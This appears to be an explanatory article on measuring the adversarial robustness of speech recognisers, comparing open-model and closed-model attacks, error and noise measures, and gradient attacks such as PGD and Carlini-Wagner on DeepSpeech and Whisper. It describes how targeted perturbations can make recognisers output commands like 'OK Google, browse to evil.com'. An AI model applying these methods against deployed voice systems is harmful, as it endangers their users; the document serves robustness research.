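# Closed-model and open-model attacks in measuring the adversarial robustness of speech recognition

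## Speech recognisers, adversarial audio and the measures used

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into written text. Dictation software, voice assistants and automatic captions depend on it. It works very well on easy material such as English read aloud, for which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, put the error rate at around 2% of words. But it can fail badly on audio that somebody has deliberately altered. A change that most listeners would ignore can turn a correct transcript into nonsense, or into a sentence chosen by the attacker. Adversarial robustness is how well a recogniser keeps transcribing correctly despite such changes. Researchers measure it by attacking the recogniser and counting the errors.

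The count depends on what the attacker can access. In the open-model setting, which most papers call white-box, the attacker has the recogniser's weights, the millions of numbers adjusted during training. In the closed-model setting, usually called black-box, the attacker lacks the weights and works from the recogniser's outputs. One recogniser can therefore have two different robustness scores, and researchers disagree about which to treat as the starting point.

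### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses a common format with 16,000 samples per second, each a 16-bit integer. A five-second sentence therefore has 80,000 samples, and an attacker may change every one of them slightly.

Most recognisers first cut this list into short frames and compute each frame's energy at different frequencies. Whisper, an OpenAI recogniser whose weights anyone can download, takes a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds, so 30 seconds of sound become 3,000 frames. A neural network then converts the frames into probabilities over small units of text. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) reports tests on some models with 31 possible outputs, essentially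 the letters, and others with 5,000 word pieces. Whisper has more than 50,000. The final step, decoding, uses these probabilities to choose the text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable unit at each step. Beam search keeps several candidate texts and picks the best at the end, often with the help of a language model that scores how plausible each word sequence is.

Speech recognisers differ in how they convert many audio frames into fewer letters. Whisper is an encoder-decoder model that produces the transcript one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on the audio and the tokens already produced. The main alternative is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which the network outputs one symbol per frame and a fixed rule then merges repeated symbols and deletes a special blank symbol. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the rule with "dinner", which would become "diner"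 without a blank between the two runs of n.

Training needs a loss, a single number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct transcript. Many frame-by-frame sequences collapse to "dinner", so the CTC loss adds up the probabilities of all of them and takes the negative logarithm of the sum. A total probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Dynamic programming computes the sum quickly without listing every sequence, which would take far too long. Encoder-decoders usually use the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the negative log probability of each correct token given the tokens before it.

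In this chain, the loss is computed after the network's probabilities and before the decoded text. Every step up to the loss is differentiable, so a tiny change in one audio sample produces a tiny change in the loss, and anyone with the weights can compute its direction. Decoding is not differentiable, because the text stays the same until one unit overtakes another in probability, and then a word changes. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, faced this problem when they tested a defence whose detection score compares decoded texts. Their simulated attacker could not differentiate through the decoder, so it had to optimise a loss taken earlier in the chain. Attacks on speech recognisers generally optimise the loss, while the published score measures errors in the text. An attacker who sees only the text cannot observe the loss directly.

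### Adversarial examples, untargeted and targeted

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs specifically designed to make a machine learning system make a mistake. Noise from a passing lorry also causes mistakes, but it is not an adversarial example because nobody designed it to do so. In most research, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to a real recording x, and the altered recording x + δ must stay within a fixed distance of x.

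An untargeted attack aims for any wrong transcript, while a targeted attack aims for a particular text. *Mitigating Closed-model Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Modeling* (Yang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) used the phrase "open the door" in its targeted test. Carlini and Wagner counted a targeted attack as successful only when the output matched the chosen phrase exactly, with no misspellings or extra characters.

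Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones because a recogniser can output so many different strings. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 200 trillion possible strings of ten characters. An untargeted attack succeeds with any string except the correct one, while a targeted attack must produce one particular string with every character right. Most of this difficulty disappears when the recogniser only chooses among ten command words, which is why Olivier and Raj regard a full English sentence as a far more demanding target than a label from such a set.

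The choice of target transcript also affects the score. The recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked outputs at most one character per frame, at 50 frames a second, so a one-second clip cannot yield a 60-character sentence. For each recording, they picked ten wrong transcripts at random from those the recogniser could in principle produce. Olivier and Raj used three target sentences and gave each recording the one closest in length to its true transcript, which is presumably easier to achieve than a random one.

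Researchers disagree about whether untargeted attacks deserve attention. Carlini and Wagner thought them usually uninteresting in audio, since making a recogniser write "sentense" for "sentence" does little for an attacker. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) reply in effect that an attacker may want to make speech unreadable to machines to evade content moderation, keyword search or audit logs. Both positions seem right, but for different amounts of damage. An untargeted result therefore means little without the number of words changed, which could range from one trivial misspelling to most of the transcript. Nafez and colleagues also point out that if a recogniser provably kept the correct transcript under every allowed perturbation, it would be safe from targeted attacks too. The reverse does not hold, because a recogniser that can never be made to write "open the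 door" might still be made to produce gibberish.

### Counting the errors

Plain accuracy does not suit transcripts, because the output and the correct text may differ in length, as Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, note. The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). A program finds the smallest number of word substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that separate the output from the correct transcript, and divides by the number of words N in the correct transcript:

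WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a speaker says "please open the front door" and the recogniser returns "please open a front door now", the output contains one substitution ("a" for "the") and one insertion ("now"). The speaker said five words, so the WER is 2/5, or 40%.

Insertions can push the WER above 100%. If the speaker says "lights off" and the output is "thanks for watching this video", two substitutions and three insertions over two words give a WER of 250%. This can only happen when the output has more words than the correct transcript, so scores above 100% partly reflect how a given model design fails. Nafez and colleagues found that Whisper under attack tends to produce loops of repeated text or fluent sentences unrelated to the audio. CTC models more often split words, for example turning "zbiory" into "z biory", which counts as two errors for one misplaced space. In one of their Whisper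 examples, a ten-word Portuguese sentence about a late train came out as seven words of subtitle credits, with no word correct and a WER of exactly 100%. A WER of 160% is therefore not necessarily a worse failure than one of 100%.

Olivier and Raj score untargeted attacks against the true transcript, so a stronger attack gives a higher WER, and targeted attacks against the attacker's chosen transcript, so a stronger attack gives a lower WER. For targeted attacks, most papers also report the attack success rate, the share of recordings on which the attack produces the chosen transcript.

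Success is harder to define for untargeted attacks, because recognisers make mistakes anyway. One of the models that Pizarro and colleagues trained had a WER of 2.04% on unaltered audiobook recordings, but it made at least one error in 25.5% of the sentences. If any wrong transcript counted as a success, about a quarter of those sentences would count without any attack. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) avoids this by counting only the recordings whose WER rises by at least a set amount. It labels this measure ASR, which elsewhere in the field stands for automatic speech recognition. Papers more commonly give the average WER before and after the attack. Readers then need to check whether a reported change is in percentage points or relative to the original WER. A rise from 2% to 20% is 18 percentage points, or 900%.

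WER also weights every word equally, so dropping "not" from an instruction raises it by the same amount as dropping "the", and no choice of threshold fixes this.

### Measuring the perturbation

A WER under attack means nothing without the size of the perturbation, since enough noise will defeat any recogniser. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, which *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) gives in its standard form:

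SNR = 20 log₁₀ (‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

Here ‖x‖ is the Euclidean norm of the speech, the square root of the sum of its squared samples, and ‖δ‖ is the same quantity for the perturbation. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation relative to the speech, with ‖δ‖/‖x‖ = 10^(−SNR/20).

| SNR | Size of perturbation relative to speech | Energy relative to speech |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 32% | 10% |
| 20 dB | 10% | 1% |
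| 30 dB | 3% | 0.1% |
| 40 dB | 1% | 0.01% |

The scale is steep. An attack at 10 dB has ten times the amplitude to play with that an attack at 30 dB has, and comparing their error rates side by side would say little about the recognisers. (Olivier and Raj print the formula with the 20 inside the logarithm, evidently a slip, since the conversion they apply in the next line agrees with the standard form.)

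Olivier and Raj take an SNR of 20 dB as a level at which noise does not disturb comprehension and 30 to 40 dB as a level at which it is imperceptible, but they warn that both thresholds are approximate. Nafez and colleagues used 27 dB, at which the perturbation has about 1/500 of the energy of the speech. They describe the result as a steady faint hiss, sometimes audible in the pauses between words. SNR can understate noise in these pauses because it pools the whole recording, so loud speech in one place offsets noise in a silence elsewhere. Pizarro and colleagues instead report segmental SNR, which averages the ratios frame by frame and follows human hearing more closely. Its values are not interchangeable with those of ordinary SNR.

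Many attacks instead cap the largest change to any single sample, known as the L-infinity norm and written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. On a waveform that runs from −1 to 1, an ε of 0.01 lets each sample move by at most 1% of the maximum amplitude. This cap does not depend on how loud the speech is. If the speech has a root-mean-square (average) level of 0.1, a perturbation that changes every sample by the full 0.01 has an SNR of 20 dB. For quieter speech with a level of 0.02, the same perturbation has an SNR of only 6 dB. Yang and colleagues report both an SNR of 10 dB and an ε of 0.01, and neither figure can be calculated from the other without knowing the loudness of the recordings. Nafez and colleagues avoid this problem by computing a separate ε for each recording from its average power, so that the SNR cannot fall below 27 dB.

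Some papers use decibels for measures other than SNR. Carlini and Wagner subtract the peak level of the speech from the peak level of the perturbation, so their average of −31 dB for one attack means that the perturbation's peak is 31 dB below the speech's. The SNR can be much lower than 31 dB, because speech has peaks far above its average level, while a perturbation can stay near its maximum throughout. If the speech peaks at five times its average level and the perturbation is at full strength everywhere, −31 dB by peaks corresponds to an SNR of about 17 dB.

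### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

A threat model sets out the conditions under which a robustness claim is supposed to hold. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the same three headings and adds whether the attack takes place during training or after deployment.

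For speech, the attacker's goal is either to cause any transcription error (an untargeted attack) or to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence. Capabilities cover what the attacker may do to the audio. They include how large the perturbation may be, whether the altered file goes straight into the recogniser or must still work after being played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone, and whether each recording gets its own perturbation or one must work for all. Knowledge covers what the attacker can find out about the recogniser, from its weights down to only the text it returns. Query access is not always classified the same way. Vassilev and colleagues list the ability to send queries as a capability, while Carlini and colleagues treat a limit on queries as part of knowledge.

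The open-model and closed-model settings differ in how much the attacker knows about the recogniser. Measuring how that difference affects a robustness score requires keeping the attacker's goal and the perturbation limit fixed, but published comparisons often change one of them along with the setting.

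## What the attacker can see in each setting

Yang and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's access to the recogniser's weights, the gradients of its loss, and its outputs.

| How the attacker makes the noise | Setting | Parameters | Gradients | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | Closed-model | No | No | Yes |
| Zeroth-order optimisation | Closed-model | No | Estimated only | Yes |
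| Fast gradient method | Open-model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Evolutionary search makes random changes to the audio and keeps the ones that work best. Zeroth-order optimisation estimates the gradient by changing the audio slightly in random directions and measuring how the output responds. The fast gradient method computes the true gradient from the model's weights.

The parameters column determines the other two, because anyone who has the weights and the code that runs them can compute the outputs and gradients for any recording. Access to the weights is therefore the only thing that separates the two settings, and a closed-model attacker has at most the outputs. Yang and colleagues' terms correspond to white-box and black-box. An open-model attacker is never worse off, since they can ignore the weights and run a closed-model attack. For this reason, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated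 Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the black-box threat model a strict subset of the white-box one.

The "Yes" under outputs is much vaguer than the rest of the table, because it covers both detailed probabilities and a bare transcript. Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that produces a probability for each of 28 symbols (the letters, a space and the CTC blank) 50 times a second, so each query with a five-second recording returns 7,000 numbers. A commercial service might return one sentence for the same recording.

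### What a query returns

An attacker with score access gets probabilities, confidence values or a loss along with the text from each query, while one with transcript-only access gets only the final text. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", gives the example of a recogniser that hears the word "lock" and assigns 90% to "lock", 7% to "look" and 3% to "lokk". Suppose a small perturbation moves ten percentage points from "lock" to "look". An attacker with score access sees the shift and pushes further in the same direction, but one with transcript-only access still sees "lock" and learns almost nothing.

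Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, put the same difficulty into a formula. Their transcript-only attacker wants audio x\* that is close to the original x and that the recogniser f transcribes as the target text y\*, and minimises

L(x\*) = D(x\*, x) if f(x\*) = y\*, and +∞ otherwise,

where D is the distance between the two recordings. The function is infinite wherever the transcript is wrong, so it gives no hint about which way to go until the attack has already succeeded. Zeroth-order optimisation in its usual form runs into this too, because it relies on a difference between two outputs, and the text usually stays the same. Yang and colleagues' second row therefore presumably assumes scores, though their table does not separate scores from text.

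Whether an attacker sees confidence scores depends on the service. When Zheng and colleagues ran their tests, Google and Microsoft returned them, while Alibaba, iFlytek and Tencent did not. According to *ALIF* (2024), a later study of attacks on commercial platforms, most commercial services return only final results. Providers can also stop returning scores at any time, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that ordinary customers would miss them.

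Some authors reserve the term "black-box" for transcript-only access. In *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition* (2022), for instance, the black-box attacker can observe only the transcribed text. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues use the term both for attacks that rely on the model's scores, which they call "score-based", and for those that rely only on its final output, which they call "decision-based". Two papers can therefore both report black-box results although one attacker received thousands of numbers per query and the other a line of text. Sometimes the attacker does not receive even the text. *PhantomSound* (2023) reports that Google's service rejected a mixture of two recordings, a standard way to start a decision-based attack, without returning anything.

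*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, divides feedback more finely. The attacker receives the predicted label alone (hard-label), confidence scores for the k most likely labels (top-k), or scores for every label. Transcript-only access is the closest equivalent to hard-label access in speech recognition, but a transcript also shows how many words have changed, whereas an image label is only right or wrong.

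Published attacks do not always exploit extra feedback, even though it should make them stronger. Suya and colleagues adapted a leading image attack to use the confidence score of the top label and gave it up to 100,000 queries. An existing attack that used only the label beat it most of the time. The researchers had found only one earlier attack designed for top-k feedback, although many commercial services provide it. A recogniser can therefore look robust at some level of access only because nobody has written a good attack for that level.

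### Queries and outside resources

The number of queries matters as well as the content of each answer. Abdullah and colleagues note that many services charge for every query and that sending too many can alert the defender. Yang and colleagues allowed at most 10,000 queries. Zheng and colleagues' overview of earlier attacks and their own two shows how much such a cap can exclude.

| Attack | What the attacker reads | Approximate queries |
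|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Probabilities | 300,000 |
| Devil's Whisper | Confidence scores | 1,500 |
| Occam | Final transcript | 30,000 |
| NI-Occam | Nothing | 0 |

A cap of 10,000 queries would have stopped both Taori and colleagues' attack and Occam well before they finished, so a closed-model result is hard to interpret without its query budget.

An attacker who cannot query the target prepares the audio elsewhere and gets one chance to use it. Abdullah and colleagues describe a caller who wants to defeat a telephone surveillance system and knows that software will transcribe the call, but never sees a transcript. Zheng and colleagues worked under a similar restriction with NI-Occam. They prepared the audio on Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, then played it to devices running assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and succeeded about half the time. The term "closed-model" covers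 both this setting and one in which the attacker can make thousands of queries. Yang and colleagues refer to "query-free" optimisation in their introduction, but they describe it as query-based in the accompanying figure's caption and allow 10,000 queries in their experiments.

Devil's Whisper needed few queries partly because its designers did much of the work offline, using a substitute model built to approximate the target. The rest of Suya and colleagues' taxonomy covers resources of this kind, including whether the attacker can query the target interactively, how detailed the feedback is, how closely the attacker's data resemble the target's training data, and whether there are enough of those data to train a useful model. The categories combine to give 24 kinds of attacker, and the survey found no published attack for half of them. One of these neglected attackers has plenty of data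 that only partly resemble the target's. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most realistic case, since anyone can collect large amounts of roughly similar material from the internet.

Academic speech tests tend to give the attacker a lot of information. Yang and colleagues trained their recognisers on LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings, and took the recordings they attacked from the same collection. An attacker who knew this could train a surrogate model on the same data. Customers of a commercial service usually don't know what data its developers used for training.

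### Grey-box attackers

Researchers use "grey-box" for any attacker between white-box and black-box, so the term covers attackers with very different capabilities. In the current edition of the NIST taxonomy (March 2025), Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers). A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query it. Their examples of grey-box attackers include one who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and another who knows the parameters but not the training data. Of these two, only the attacker who knows the parameters can compute the target's gradients.

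Taken literally, this would make someone who downloads Whisper without its training recordings a grey-box attacker. However, for white-box attacks on deployed models, Vassilev and colleagues require only knowledge of the architecture and parameters. That version seems better for this purpose. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2020) explains that a white-box attacker may know nothing about the training data, but that having the finished model is strictly more powerful for making adversarial examples than knowing how it was trained.

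Ge and colleagues also describe a "translucent-box" attacker, who knows the architecture, the defence, the training algorithm and the distribution of the training data, but not the final parameters. This attacker can repeat the training process and attack the resulting surrogate models. Other researchers call this setting black-box. Ge and colleagues object to that label because the attacker knows so much about the system, and because training surrogates is very different from sending large numbers of queries.

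Abdullah and colleagues classify attackers by their knowledge of five components of a speech system: the task, audio preprocessing, feature extraction, the neural network and the decoder. A white-box attacker knows all five, a grey-box attacker knows some, and a black-box attacker knows only the task, for example that the system transcribes English. A "no-box" attacker knows none. Their grey-box example is Microsoft's Azure speaker recognition service, whose feature extraction was publicly documented but whose preprocessing and network were not. They record queries separately from knowledge, so a no-box attacker may still query the system. Kenansville, one of the attacks in their survey, combines no-box knowledge with 15 queries.

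The setting depends on whether the attacker has the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights is in the open-model setting, even without the training data. An attacker who knows only the architecture, the features or the training recipe is in the closed-model setting, where this extra knowledge is useful mainly for building a surrogate.

### Knowing the weights and knowing the defence

An attacker can have a recogniser's weights or knowledge of the detector that screens its inputs, either one without the other. Many definitions merge the two. Vassilev and colleagues include knowledge of the defences in white-box access, as do Athalye and colleagues, who withhold only the random numbers that a defence draws while it runs. Ge and colleagues complain that some researchers write "black-box" when they mean that the attack does not specifically target the defence. Such an attack reveals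 little about the defence, because a real attacker may well study it.

Yang and colleagues treat the two separately. Their attacker lacks the weights but optimises the noise against the recogniser and its detector together, which they call adaptive noise. This may require less knowledge than "adaptive" suggests. If an attacker sends queries to the whole defended system, the detector influences the answers whether or not the attacker knows that it exists. An attacker who also knows the detector's design can do more. For example, one detector that Yang and colleagues used for comparison cuts a recording into segments and checks whether the outputs for the segments agree with the output for the whole. An attacker who knew this could look for noise that keeps these outputs consistent. Without that knowledge, the attacker might waste thousands of queries on audio that the detector always catches.

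Carlini and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence will stay secret, even if the model's weights do, following Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography. They see no justification for studying a "zero-knowledge" attacker, who is unaware of the defence. In a closed-model test, such an attacker would lack both the weights and knowledge of the defence, so a good robustness score could come from either restriction.

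### Four hard cases

Many closed-model tests use a model whose weights are available to the tester. Taori and colleagues had full access to DeepSpeech but treated it as a black box. This still counts as a closed-model attack because it did not use the weights, and the result is a reasonable estimate of how a similar recogniser with secret weights would do. It is a poor estimate of how safe DeepSpeech is, since a real attacker would have no reason to ignore the weights. Researchers with a local copy can also change settings that a customer of a closed service could not change without the provider's help. Taori and colleagues switched DeepSpeech from its usual beam search, with 500 candidates, to greedy decoding, although they acknowledge that considering many candidates makes decoding more robust. Reports of closed-model results on a public model should therefore list whatever the tester changed,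 as well as the query count.

Taori and colleagues write that a real attacker would have only an interface that returns text, but their own attack uses the network's output scores. Zheng and colleagues class the attack as black-box, and Abdullah and colleagues class it as grey-box. The attacker does not have the weights, so the attack belongs to the closed-model setting, with the most generous form of score access. Someone who saw only the word "black-box" might conclude that the attack would work on a commercial service, which Zheng and colleagues consider unrealistic for any closed-source recogniser. A service that returned a single confidence value would not provide enough information to run the attack as designed. Papers also differ on what information other attacks use. Abdullah and colleagues list Devil's Whisper as using only the label, while Zheng and colleagues list it as using confidence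 scores. When Zheng and colleagues reproduced it on three services that return no such scores, they had to leave out the step that involves them.

Suppose a company downloads a public recogniser, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on its own recordings and keeps the result secret. The attacker lacks the final weights, so this is the closed-model setting, though Vassilev and colleagues would call it grey-box if the attacker knows the architecture. But the attacker may have the original public weights, and can compute as many gradients on them as they like without querying the company's system. Suya and colleagues treat public pretrained models separately for this reason. Anyone who uses such a model benefits indirectly from its training data without having the data. Abdullah and colleagues' scheme handles this case badly because it puts the architecture and the weights into the same component.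 "Closed-model" here covers anything from light fine-tuning that barely changes most weights to thorough retraining. To interpret a robustness score, readers would need to know which public model the company used, how much fine-tuning changed it, and whether the attacker knew its origin.

Finally, a manufacturer may ship the model inside a device that the attacker owns. Yang and colleagues class both on-device and cloud recognisers as closed-model because layers of security prevent users from extracting gradients. This is correct as long as the protection holds. Suya and colleagues discuss a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that keeps the parameters encrypted. They treat this as black-box access with unlimited queries, since no provider is there to charge for the queries or notice them. Time may be the main constraint.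 If the device accepts sound only through its microphone and each query takes five seconds, 10,000 queries take about 14 hours and 300,000 take a little over 17 days, which a patient attacker could manage. Owning the hardware also permits side-channel attacks, in which, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, the attacker infers secrets from signals such as running time, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. If a side-channel attack or any other method exposes the weights, the attacker moves to the open-model setting for every device that runs the same model, and so does anyone with whom the attacker shares the weights.

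## Attacks that use the model's weights

The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each audio sample. An attacker with the weights computes it by backpropagation, the algorithm developers use to train neural networks. A single backward pass gives all 80,000 values for a five-second recording. An attacker with score access who changed the samples one at a time would need about 80,000 queries to get the same values.

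In training, developers keep the audio fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the audio. An untargeted attack is then an optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the recogniser, y the correct transcript, L the loss and ε the limit on the size of the perturbation. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss on the chosen sentence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the untargeted problem as the inner part of a larger one, in which the developer looks for weights that minimise the highest loss an attacker can cause. They also point out that nobody can be certain that an attack has found the worst perturbation. A WER measured under attack is therefore only a lower bound on the highest WER possible within the same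 limit.

### Why small perturbations are enough

For a very small perturbation, the change in the loss is roughly the sum, over all samples, of the change in each sample times the rate at which the loss changes with that sample. Suppose there are 80,000 samples and the rates all have the same size g. If the attacker moves every sample by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, the loss rises by about 80,000εg. Random noise of the same size raises the loss at some samples and lowers it at others, so most of the effects cancel and the typical total is √80,000 × εg, or about 283εg. The designed perturbation is therefore about 283 times as effective. Real gradients are uneven and the approximation breaks down as the perturbation grows, so the exact figure means little, but the calculation shows why a designed perturbation can cause serious errors even when random noise of the same size is harmless.

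*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) measured this difference on 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings. It compared random noise with a gradient attack, with the same limit on the change to each sample, using the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, a CTC recogniser from Meta. The table gives the WER in each case.

| Cap (ε) | Whisper, random noise | Whisper, attack | wav2vec 2.0, random noise | wav2vec 2.0, attack |
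|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.2% | 38.5% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.005 | 5.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 17.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 95.5% | 5.2% | 34.1% |

On unaltered speech, the two models had WERs of 5.3% and 3.9%, so random noise made almost no difference except at the largest cap. The random and designed noise scored similarly on automatic measures of sound quality, so loss of quality cannot explain the gap in WER.

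### Projected gradient descent

In the simplest gradient attack, the attacker computes the gradient at the original recording and, in one step, moves every sample by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Carlini and Wagner tried this fast gradient sign method on DeepSpeech and found that it could cause errors but could not produce a chosen sentence. The loss on the target fell quickly at first, then levelled off far above the value at which the target appeared in the transcript. The gradient describes the loss only near the original recording, and a targeted perturbation has to move further away.

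Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sgn(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

1. The attacker starts from the original recording, usually with a little random noise within the limit.
2. The attacker runs the recogniser on the current audio xₜ, computes the loss against the correct transcript y, and backpropagates to get the gradient ∇ₓL.
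3. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every sample moves up or down by the same step α.
4. The projection Π enforces the limit. Any sample that has moved more than ε from its original value goes back to exactly ε away. If the limit is an SNR, the attacker scales the whole perturbation down until it fits.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Prescott and colleagues used 100 steps of ε/40, or 0.00025 each when ε = 0.01. If a step moved a sample from 0.0099 to 0.01015 above its original value, the projection would bring it back to 0.01. The 100 steps add up to 2.5ε, enough to move a sample from one end of its allowed range to the other.

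The loss has many separate peaks within the limit, so PGD could get stuck on a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD became the most popular test of robustness, though later work found that it can fail badly on some models.

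### The Carlini and Wagner attack

PGD fixes the size of the perturbation and measures the damage. Carlini and Wagner did the opposite. They fixed the target sentence and looked for the quietest perturbation that would produce it. Ideally, they would have minimised the size of δ on the condition that the transcript equals the target t. Since decoding is not differentiable, they replaced this condition with a loss ℓ that measures how far the recogniser is from outputting t:

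minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t) while the peak level of δ stays below τ

The first term penalises loud perturbations, the second penalises outputs that differ from the target, and the constant c sets the balance between them. When Carlini and Wagner tried to minimise the peak level directly, the optimisation tended to oscillate, so they minimised the energy ‖δ‖² and capped the peak at τ. They started with a high τ. Whenever the recogniser produced the target, they lowered τ and continued from the current perturbation, until they could find no further solution.

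In 2018, Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech using 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings, with ten target transcriptions for each clip. They succeeded in all 1,000 cases within 5,000 iterations. The average distortion was −31 dB, and most cases were between −15 and −45 dB. These figures compare the peak of the added noise with the peak of the original recording, so they are not signal-to-noise ratios. Because the attack had no fixed limit on the noise, the distortion is more informative than the 100% success rate. Generating one adversarial recording took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per recording in batches of ten.

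The distortion required also rose by about 0.1 dB for each extra character in the target. Longer original speech made the attack easier, perhaps partly because a long recording contains many sounds that the attacker can silence to leave something close to the target, whereas a short one forces the attacker to create new sounds. Making DeepSpeech output nothing took less than −45 dB of distortion, while making it transcribe classical music as a sentence took −20 dB on average.

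The choice of loss also affected the result. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", the CTC loss still rewards making the A more certain, which wastes part of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner designed a second loss that ignores characters once they are correct, and the average distortion fell to −38 dB. However, the resulting audio was guaranteed to work only with greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcript was often close to the target but did not match it.

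Random noise too weak to affect normal speech was enough to destroy these perturbations. Carlini and Wagner could make them withstand such noise with about 10 dB more distortion, or MP3 compression with about 15 dB more, but none of the recordings worked when played through a loudspeaker. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) reports a gradient attack that works through the air, although listeners still hear the perturbation as noise. Making it quieter required exponentially more iterations.

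### Attacks on Whisper

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether Whisper, which was trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of varied speech, is harder to fool than the now-obsolete DeepSpeech. Their untargeted attacks used 200 steps of PGD on 75 LibriSpeech recordings. Their targeted attacks used 17 recordings and one target, "OK Google, browse to evil.com".

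The original Carlini and Wagner attack did not work well against Whisper, mainly because the first token was hard to change. A wrong first token presumably makes the rest of the target less likely, so Olivier and Raj doubled that token's weight in the loss. They initially capped the perturbation at 0.1, an SNR of about 15 dB, and multiplied the cap by 0.7 after each success, up to eight times.

| Whisper model | WER, unaltered | WER, white noise at 0 dB | WER, PGD at 40 dB | WER, PGD at 35 dB | Targeted successes | Average SNR when targeted |
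|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, English only | 3.0% | 64.7% | 81.7% | 92.8% | 17 of 17 | 38.7 dB |
| Medium, English only | 1.7% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 52.9% | 13 of 17 | 40.5 dB |
| Base, multilingual | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% | 13 of 17 | 35.1 dB |
| Medium, multilingual | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB |
| Large, multilingual | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

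The white noise in this table is as loud as the speech. PGD at 40 dB did about as much damage to the medium and large models as the white noise did, with one ten-thousandth of the energy. Larger models held up better, but a WER of 34% from a practically inaudible change would still ruin most captions. Olivier and Raj also attacked a model of similar size to Whisper small that had been trained only on LibriSpeech, and the two did about equally badly under PGD. The protection that Whisper's huge training set gave it against random noise did not extend to adversarial noise.

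Olivier and Raj give the SNR of their perturbations as 35 to 45 dB. That range fits the untargeted attacks and most of the smaller models, but targeted attacks on the three largest multilingual models needed louder noise, with average SNRs of 26.6 to 32.0 dB. Two of these averages contradict the paper's statement that a targeted attack counted as successful only above 30 dB. With 17 recordings, each one changes a model's success rate by about six percentage points, so the differences in success between models are weak evidence. SNR falls more consistently as multilingual models get larger, which may mean that multilingual training gives some protection against targeted attacks.

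Multilingual models can also be attacked through language detection, the step before transcription that classifies the audio into one of a limited set of languages. Thirty steps of PGD at 45 dB usually changed the predicted language. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which made up little of Whisper's training data, the wrong prediction raised the WER above 100%.

Speech recognition models are still vulnerable to these attacks. In 2026, Pizarro and colleagues ran the Carlini and Wagner attack for 4,000 iterations on three versions of Whisper. Two versions produced the exact target sentence for all 100 recordings, and the third did so for 92.

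### Speech Robust Bench

Most studies test a few models under their own conditions, so their results are hard to compare. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) tests many recognisers on the same 114 kinds of altered speech, including background noise, echoes and special effects. Two of its tests are adversarial, and in both the attacker has access to the model's weights.

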